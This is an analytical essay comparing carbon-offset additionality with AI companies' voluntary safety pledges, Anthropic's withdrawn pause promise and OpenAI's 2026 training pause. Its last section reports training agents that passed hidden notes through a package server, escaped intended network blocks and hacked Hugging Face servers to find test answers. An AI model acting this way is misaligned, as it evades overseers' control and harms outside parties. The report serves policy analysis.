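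Companies that dropped in the rankings reduced their own emissions if doing so was cheap. If it was expensive, they instead offset an extra 41% to 57% of their 2018 direct emissions, compared with similar companies that did not drop. Companies without a board committee on ESG issues bought more credits, but not better ones. Companies that used credits without a quality rating regained their rankings and investors much as companies that made real cuts did. Kim and colleagues estimate that a typical poorly governed company paid only about $43,000 for the extra credits.

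This is good evidence that some companies use credits to look better, but weaker evidence that credits replace their own cuts. The change in ratings shows how companies respond to a downgrade when credits are available, but nobody observed the same companies without credits. Those that would have found cuts expensive might have done nothing. Kim and colleagues also find that companies using more credits tend to have higher emissions the following year. This is a correlation with the same basic weakness as the industry's figures, although it points the opposite way.

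The amounts involved may also be small, because the companies that rely most on credits often have the least to cut. Financial companies have low direct emissions and offset nearly all of them, while energy companies and utilities offset almost none of theirs. After a downgrade, companies in fossil fuels and heavy industry were more likely to cut emissions directly.

### When the rules accept a credit instead of a cut

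Many carbon pricing laws let companies buy credits instead of cutting their own emissions. Macintosh, Trencher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Carbon credits are failing to help with climate change* that governments should remove offsets from these schemes. This is consistent with co-author Probst's finding that voluntary credits make little difference to most companies' plans. Voluntary buyers may treat credits as an addition to their own cuts, while companies over their legal limit buy them to avoid making the cuts.

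About 40% of carbon pricing schemes allow offsets, according to *How offsets are hampering decarbonisation and undermining carbon markets* (2025), a summary from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which one of the co-authors directs. If a company can cut a ton of emissions for $60 or buy a credit for $25, it will buy the credit and postpone any cut that costs more than $25 a ton. False credits cost little to supply, so they lower the price of credits and lead companies to postpone more cuts.

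Australia's Safeguard Mechanism, for example, limits the emissions of industrial facilities that emit more than 100,000 tons a year, and most of the limits tighten by 4.9% annually. The Clean Energy Regulator's *2024–25 Safeguard Mechanism data insights* reports that 141 of the 208 facilities exceeded their limits that year, by a total of 13.7 million tons. To compensate, their operators handed in 10.8 million offset credits and 2.6 million credits from facilities that had stayed below their limits. In the two years after a 2023 reform, the covered facilities' net emissions fell by 17.5 million tons, but about two-thirds of that drop came from credits, and actual emissions fell by 5.8 million tons.

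The regulator sees this as the scheme working as intended. Credits let a facility obey the law while it installs cleaner technology, and tighter limits make it more expensive to keep relying on them. The regulator also considers Australian credits high in integrity. Macintosh disagrees about several of the main types, and told the Australian National University that these types have helped hold the carbon price to about a third of the level needed. If half of the 10.8 million offset credits were false, the scheme allowed 5.4 million tons of emissions that were not offset.

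*Climate policy experts call for "excluding or phasing out offsets"*, by reddmonitor, quotes Macintosh and colleagues as saying that schemes with high enough carbon prices have generally not allowed offsets. This doesn't prove that offsets caused the low prices elsewhere, because a government willing to impose a high price may also be more willing to refuse offsets.

Lawmakers may also agree to a stricter emissions limit because credits are available, so it is similarly uncertain what the limit would be without them. In March 2026 the EU adopted a target of cutting emissions by 90% from 1990 levels by 2040. According to the European Commission, international credits can supply up to 5 percentage points of this, leaving 85% to cut at home. For every 100 tons it emitted in 1990, the EU may then emit 15 in 2040 instead of 10. The credits replace 5 tons of cuts if the EU would have adopted a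 90% target without them, but none if it would have settled for 85%. The rule allows credits to substitute for cuts under the current target, but it doesn't show which target the EU would have adopted without credits.

With that qualification, a credit certainly replaces a buyer's own cut when a rule accepts the credit and the buyer uses it to avoid a cut the rule would otherwise require. Where no rule does this, replacement depends on how the buyer behaves, and anyone who claims it happened has to show that the buyer would otherwise have cut more.

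A company's voluntary target falls in between, because the company writes the rule and can change it. Companies often don't disclose the rule. *Understanding the Use of Carbon Credits by Companies* (Trouwloon, Streck and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 482 large companies with climate pledges, of which 45% said they intended to use offsets, 7% said they would not, and 48% were unclear.

The same distinction applies to AI safety. If a law excused developers from government testing once they had hired an auditor, the audit would replace the government's tests by rule, and the main uncertainty would be whether the audit was as good as the tests. If lawmakers drop a bill after developers sign a pledge, the timing alone doesn't show that the pledge was the reason. Better evidence would be a lawmaker who had planned to vote for the bill and cited the pledge when changing sides.

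## The 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul pledges

It is easier to check what companies did after signing the two best-known AI safety pledges than what they got in return. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In May 2024, 16 companies made another set of promises to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul.

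### What the companies promised

The White House promises range from specific to very broad. The companies said they would red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find dangerous behavior, and protect model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. They would share information about risks, reward outsiders for reporting flaws, mark AI-generated images and audio, and publish reports on what their models can and can't do. They also promised to study harms such as bias and to use AI on problems like climate change and cancer. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* says the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The preamble, in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), calls them "only a first step" toward binding obligations.

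Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies promised to red-team their models but did not say how the results would affect a release. Under the commitments as written, a company could discover that its model helped people make pathogens, report the problem and release the model anyway.

The Seoul signatories went further by each promising to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to say what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it couldn't stay below it, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The signatories also reaffirmed nearly the whole White House list, which they now called "current best practices".

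### Which models the White House promises covered

In the July 2023 version, promises about particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Examples of that frontier included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that this excluded every system no more capable than GPT-4. Inflection could have released a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it and still kept its promise to red-team.

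This limit made it hard for the pledge to change what companies did. A company about to overtake GPT-4 had plenty of money and public attention, so it probably would have tested its new model without the pledge. A pledge was more likely to change behavior at companies further behind, but this one mostly didn't cover their next models.

It is also unclear whether the frontier was fixed or moved with each new release. The words "currently released models" suggest it was fixed, in which case later models came into scope as they passed GPT-4. If it moved, the promises covered only a model that outperformed every other model on the market.

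The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model instead. It therefore covered a new flagship model from Cohere, a smaller developer that joined that month, even if the model was much weaker than GPT-4. This made the pledge more likely to change what companies did, though a company could still release a smaller model without testing it.

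### How well the companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the pledge. They used the pledge's wording to turn its eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three questions about cybersecurity, detecting insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each company and agreed on 76% of the answers. The whole team discussed the rest.

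A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. News reports and leaks didn't count. A zero can therefore mean that a company broke a promise or that it kept the promise without publishing the evidence. Adobe, for instance, said it red-teamed its image generator but didn't say which risks it looked for, so it got no point.

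The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Promise | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated images and audio | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
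| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The top score is high partly because Wang and colleagues automatically gave full marks to the half of the companies that made no audio or image models. The other eight still averaged 84%.

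The paper's average score for weight security is 17% if Palantir gets zero, as in the text, and 23% if it gets full marks, as in the table of results. Weight security has the lowest average either way. Its score may also be the least informative, since a company that describes its defenses in detail could help a thief.

Companies scored even lower on some of the 30 questions. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

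### Why a high score can mean that nothing changed

None of these percentages is an achievement ratio. They measure compliance, meaning whether a company does what it promised, and not additionality.

Suppose company A followed 25 of the 30 practices before it signed and still follows 25, while company B went from 4 to 10. A scores 83% and B scores 33%, but only B has adopted new practices since signing, and it may have adopted those six for reasons other than the pledge.

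The study could not separate what companies did because of their pledges from what they would have done anyway. Its automated search covered everything since the beginning of 2023, so a test from that spring could count toward a promise the company made in July. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a company has to tell customers what a model does in order to sell it.

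The scores also suggest adverse selection, as with forest credits. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, even though both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the promises better. The promises also fit a few of the later signatories poorly, because those companies mostly don't develop models and have few weights to protect.

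Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future pledges publish reports on what they did, partly to clarify whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise. These reports would be most useful if companies also disclosed what they were doing before they signed.

### Red-teaming before and after the pledge

By the end of 2024, seven of the 16 companies had published enough to earn the point for internal red-teaming: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Eight earned the point for using outside testers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they tested for every kind of risk on the White House list.

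At least three of the seven companies were red-teaming before July 2023. Anthropic published a paper on its methods in 2022. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Meta released its Llama 2 model three days before the White House announcement, with a paper describing red-teaming by more than 350 people. These companies were already doing what they promised. They may have tested more thoroughly afterwards, but a yes-or-no score can't show that.

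Companies that never signed the White House pledge have also promised red-teaming. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge that mentions it, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results. In a survey the paper cites, only 3 of 13 Chinese developers had published results from any risk evaluation.

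If companies outside the pledge would have started testing without it, signatories probably would have too. But the outsiders may have copied the signatories, in which case comparing the two groups would understate the pledge's effect.

Newer grades allow a rough comparison. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The risk assessment grades cover dangerous-capability tests and outside testing, among other things.

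| Company | White House pledge | Seoul pledge | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ |
| xAI | No | Yes | D− |
| Mistral | No | Yes | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | No | Yes | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

All four White House signatories did better at red-teaming than the other five companies. But they are large American developers under heavy public scrutiny, and three of them were red-teaming before the pledge. Mistral and Z.ai promised at Seoul to red-team their models, but got the same grade as two companies that signed neither pledge. So signing was evidently not enough to produce good testing, and the White House signatories' lead probably comes more from their resources and earlier habits than from the pledge. Red-teaming therefore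 offers little evidence that the pledges changed what companies did.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The case is stronger for safety frameworks, because most of the companies that published one had none before the Seoul pledge. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed in February 2025, just before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of signatories to 20.

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's companion page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists the other eight. Six of them had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI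 that runs on its devices. In the most recent count, which covers only seven signatories, the Future of Life Institute found that five had a framework as of June 2026, while Mistral and Z.ai still had none.

The timing suggests that the pledge had an effect. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted 12, and nine months later it still counted 12. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 around the time of the Paris summit. Some of these companies may also have been preparing for the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. But that doesn't explain why so many of them published around the pledge's deadline, six months earlier.

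The pledge cannot have prompted all 12 frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Magic published its own in July 2024, about seven months before it signed. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, so it is unclear whether the pledge prompted it. The other eight companies published after the Seoul pledge existed. If all 20 signatories claim a framework as a result of the pledge, at most eight or nine of those claims can be true, which is an achievement ratio of 40% to 45%. The true figure is lower if some of the eight would have published anyway.

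This ratio counts documents, which may reduce risk very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

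In METR's comparison, only 9 of the 12 frameworks include the conditions for halting a release that companies promised at Seoul, so fewer than half of the signatories have published such conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally by mid-2026.

The pledge also matters less now that the law requires some of the same things. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so their frameworks no longer count under the regulatory surplus rule. Several leading developers published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, and the improvements were probably due more to the law than to the Seoul pledge.

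### What it costs to break a pledge

Defenders of pledges can reasonably argue that a promise to continue existing practices is useful because it may stop companies from doing less later. Wildeford describes AI developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is tempted to cut corners because its rivals might. Suppose a company tested each model for four weeks in 2023 and, without a pledge, competition would have pushed it down to one week by 2025. If the pledge keeps it at four, three of those weeks are additional, even though a before-and-after comparison shows no change.

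For the pledges to work, breaking them must have consequences. Wildeford argues that companies know the public and the government are watching, and that backsliding can provoke outrage or new rules. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, who claims experience with voluntary commitments in other industries, gives other reasons a company might keep its pledge. Abandoning it makes the company look untrustworthy to its own staff. If the company used the pledge in advertising or told shareholders about it, it may face lawsuits. And once a large organization has created a team and procedures, they are hard to get rid of.

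There is good evidence that people use pledges to hold companies to account. A year after the White House announcement, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Four developers had also agreed in 2023 to give the British government's AI testing institute access to models before release, and *Politico* reported the following April that three had not done so. When Computer Weekly raised this with the British government during the Seoul summit, officials replied that the new agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

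There is much weaker evidence that breaking a pledge harms a company. In June 2026, Mistral and Z.ai were 16 months past the Seoul deadline, and the pledge contains no penalty for missing it. Google dropped a 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and Wildeford, who supports voluntary commitments, concedes that companies can withdraw from them with "minimal immediate repercussions". In February 2026, Anthropic drew public criticism for withdrawing its promise to pause, but the criticism did not prevent the withdrawal. These are only the visible cases, though, and a company that considered breaking a promise and decided against it would leave no public trace.

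Courts might eventually impose a larger cost. When judges decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do. If most leading developers red-team their models, a victim's lawyer could argue that a developer that skipped this testing was careless. Wildeford takes this argument from legal scholars and cites no ruling against an AI company based on it. The argument also depends on what companies do, so a practice that became common without any pledge could support it just as well.

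Vague promises weaken all of these mechanisms, because nobody can punish a company for breaking a promise if nobody can tell whether it did. Stelling and colleagues found that the wording of current frameworks often makes it hard to tell whether a company has complied. The clearest penalty is in SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million for each time a large developer violates its own framework. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

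## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal in 2026

A company can also get out of a promise without breaking it, by rewriting the document that contains it. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to remove a commitment to stop developing models it could not make safe. The commitment had lasted almost two and a half years, and its removal is the equivalent of a failure of permanence in a carbon credit.

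### How the promise worked

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Its models were then at level 2, which meant they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic would have to secure the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. Before releasing it, Anthropic would have to have world-class experts try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it.

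Anthropic promised to pause training or "delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build a model before it could meet the safeguards for that model's level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in its effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms. It aimed for tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger begins. If the danger began at 600 units, the tests would give a warning from 100. A model that raised no alarm at 99 units would be tested again by 396, still in time for a warning. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this sixfold margin, and that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence.

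Anthropic also wrote in the 2023 policy that the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe.

That position had softened well before 2026. Anthropic reserved the right, in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. (OpenAI's framework has a similar clause.) If Anthropic lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

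### What changed in February 2026

| Version | When Anthropic promised to stop | How rivals mattered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | When a model neared a danger level and its safeguards were not ready | Only in an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | Much the same, but equally strong interim safeguards could replace the full ones | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without them |
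| February 2026 | When it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, or when all its rivals can show that their risks are contained and it cannot yet match them | The promise depends on them |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations still call for a strong argument that a model won't cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

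The remaining promise to delay applies only when Anthropic is far ahead or every relevant competitor is careful, so it doesn't cover a close race with at least one careless rival, when competition puts the most pressure on safety. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Anthropic kept its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons and promised to "maintain or improve" them. It also kept an executive in charge of the policy, a channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its procedures.

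Anthropic added a public list of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks that other developers pose, it has to explain that reasoning in the report. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the policy, have to approve. An outside reviewer has to assess any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

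### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise is that total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had moved slowly and that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are out before they finish.

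A company acting alone might also be unable to implement some of the later safeguards. Anthropic cited a finding by RAND, a research organization, that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. According to Semafor, one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

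This is partly a leakage argument, but leakage occurs only if rivals create more risk because Anthropic has stopped. Suppose four developers each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a system over some period. The chance that at least one does is about 18.5%. If one pauses and the others change nothing, that chance falls to 14.3%. The pause increases the total risk only if it pushes the others above about 6.6% each, perhaps because they win the paused company's customers and spend the money on training bigger models sooner.

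The argument is stronger for misuse. A criminal who wants help with a pathogen needs only one capable model without safeguards, so if a rival already offers one, a pause at Anthropic removes little risk. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's safeguards would also achieve little, but it kept them, presumably because they are a much smaller sacrifice than a pause. The length of the pause also matters, because a company might lose its influence and its best researchers if it stopped for two years but probably not if it stopped for two months.

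Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a forecast, before keeping it became burdensome. Two weeks earlier, it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, though it said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause, because it required security that Anthropic already had and a written case that the risks from misaligned models were under control. Later thresholds required level 4 safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet fully defined.

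If pausing alone is pointless while rivals continue, it was probably pointless in 2023 too, since Anthropic had rivals then, and the original promise got too much credit from the start. Anthropic says it hoped other companies and governments would be ready to act together by the time models reached the higher levels. That makes the promise a reasonable bet on coordination, but Anthropic did not publish it as one. A promise to pause if rivals did the same would have described its value more accurately and given rivals a reason to join.

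### A reversal with no buffer

Carbon crediting programs expect some forests to burn, so they hold back a share of each project's credits in a common reserve called a buffer pool. For example, a program might issue 100 credits for a forest, let the owner sell 80, and put the other 20 in the pool. If a fire later releases 15 tons of carbon, the program cancels 15 credits from the pool, and the buyers' claims remain valid. But an owner who chooses to cut the trees down usually has to replace the credits.

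Anthropic chose to withdraw its promise, so the withdrawal is more like logging a forest that backs carbon credits than losing it to fire. But a forest stores carbon until it is lost, whereas Anthropic does not list a pause among its policy's successes. A closer comparison is a landowner who sells credits for leaving trees alone in 2030 and cancels the deal in 2026.

Nobody set anything aside in case Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Anthropic had promised to plan for the money it would need during a pause, but it owed nobody anything if it dropped the commitment. The Risk Reports are its closest equivalent to replacement credits. They may well reduce risk by informing governments and the public, but no outside body judged whether they made up for the loss of the commitment. A real buffer might be money held by an independent trustee, who would give it to outside safety research if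 the company withdrew. That would not bring back the pause, but the company would lose money by withdrawing.

Anthropic had pointed to the promise when presenting itself to governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British support for policies like its own, it said the commitment to pause was perhaps "the most notable aspect" of its policy. Its reputation for caution probably also helped it recruit. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who resigned in September 2026 wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. Neither example shows how much was due to the promise rather than to Anthropic's general reputation.

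Little of this can be recovered. An employee who joined because of the promise can resign, but Anthropic keeps the models she helped build. Officials can stop trusting the company, but decisions they made while they trusted it may be hard to undo. Anthropic was also still able to raise money without the promise. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company's stock market debut in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Those investors can't have been relying on the promise, because Anthropic had withdrawn it nine months earlier.

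### Safeguards the policy brought about

The policy improved safety even though Anthropic later withdrew the promise to pause. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards, although it was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold. The safeguards include classifiers, separate AI models that check what users ask and what the main model answers, and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They also include stronger protection for model weights. Anthropic says it built increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the policy.

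A promise to pause can reduce risk without ever causing a pause. Anthropic set the requirement for safeguards in 2023, published plans for them in October 2024 and activated them in May 2025. Its own rules barred it from releasing its next model without them, so it had a commercial reason to hurry. Anthropic did weaken the standard slightly that month, when it decided that level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the threats at that level did not warrant it.

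Anthropic might have added some of these protections without the policy. Other developers have added similar classifiers for biological weapons, though they may have copied Anthropic. The policy probably made the safeguards stronger and sped up their introduction, but nobody can say by how much.

Anthropic also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took eight months. Part of the credit belongs to the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, now called METR, who were already developing the framework on which Anthropic modeled its commitments. If METR and Anthropic each claimed full credit for the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, they would be double counting.

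The level 3 safeguards remain in place, although Anthropic has withdrawn the promise that produced them. Anthropic has also met some of its new, nonbinding goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers, almost three months early. The system was meant to match or beat everything that outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty program could find. Anthropic set this goal and graded the result itself, but the target wasn't trivially easy, since the company had only "moderate confidence" of success when it began.

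### The November 2026 statement and the training delay

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and raced to build AI that improves itself. They include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the economics Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center's announcement cited the February withdrawal and accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

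In offset terms, the signatories accuse Anthropic of substitution, because they think it used a reputation for safety to gain money, staff and power. Their statement gives no evidence of what any investor or employee would have done without the pledge. "Quietly" is also an unfair description of the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained in a long public post. The word better fits the 2025 clause about rivals, which was in a footnote.

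Other critics think the promise addressed the wrong risks. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots already do. She describes the change as the company dropping a "veneer of safety".

Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares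 rose on the news.

Anthropic therefore paused alone for six weeks, although it had declined to promise to do so. It presumably did not expect the delay to increase total risk, which suggests that its argument against pausing alone applies mainly to long pauses. The delay also makes the old promise look less additional, since Anthropic might have made some of the required pauses anyway. But the promise mattered most when Anthropic's leaders would not want to pause, and a delay they chose is little evidence of what they would do in that situation.

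## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its 2026 training pause

OpenAI's actions in 2026 are the strongest candidate so far for a costly risk reduction caused by a safety framework. After its models hacked another company that summer, OpenAI suspended some of its most important training, and in September it cancelled a new model shortly before its planned release. Its framework includes a rule about halting development, but that rule may not be why OpenAI stopped.

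### When the framework requires a halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two levels for each, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI then needs strong security during the model's development and safeguards before its release. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

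At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development too, even for a model it never plans to release. Until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough, it is supposed to "halt further development". A Safety Advisory Group drawn from OpenAI's own leaders makes recommendations, which top management can reject.

OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasons that a careless rival limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared.

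The clause lets a rival's weak safeguards set the baseline for OpenAI's own. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards hold the yearly chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a power grid to 1%. A rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, and the chance rises to 5%, because criminals use whichever model is easier to exploit. OpenAI can now relax its safeguards until its model alone would create a 4% chance. Criminals still prefer the rival's model, so the total stays at 5% and OpenAI's "marginal risk", the amount it adds, is zero. If the rival's safeguards weaken further and the chance rises to 10%, ten times the original, OpenAI can relax its own to 9% and again add nothing. If the rival then fixes its model, the chance falls only to 9%, because criminals switch to OpenAI's. The clause would require OpenAI to tighten its safeguards again, but criminals could use its model until it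 did.

The example works only for misuse. Each developer's accident risk adds to the total, so OpenAI could not honestly conclude that relaxing its protections against accidents leaves the overall risk unchanged.

Rivals also affect decisions outside the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment under the clause but made no equally specific promise about these judgments. It did not invoke the clause when it announced the 2026 pause.

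### The Hugging Face incident

In May 2026, AI agents in training at OpenAI began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. By May 26, some had used it to reach the internet, although OpenAI had meant to block their access. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that an internal team noticed both behaviors around that time. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

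The agents' activity crashed Artifactory on July 4. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its tests on July 7. A day later, agents found another way out. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, and they looked for the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 10 and 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed its role on July 21.

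A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, according to OpenAI (2026). The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High.

The framework may have contributed to the accident. It calls for tests on versions of a model that almost never refuse, so that OpenAI can see everything the model can do. The agents broke into Hugging Face during one of these tests. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

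A second concern arose on the night of August 6. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the hack.

### What OpenAI stopped

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Runs of its top models in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident |
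| August 7 | Work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | The possible Critical rating |
| By August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run, for longer | Both |
| September 25 | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, for up to four weeks | Another escape, on September 20 |
| September 28 | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests |

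"The pause" usually refers to the third row. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI did not quantify the delays.

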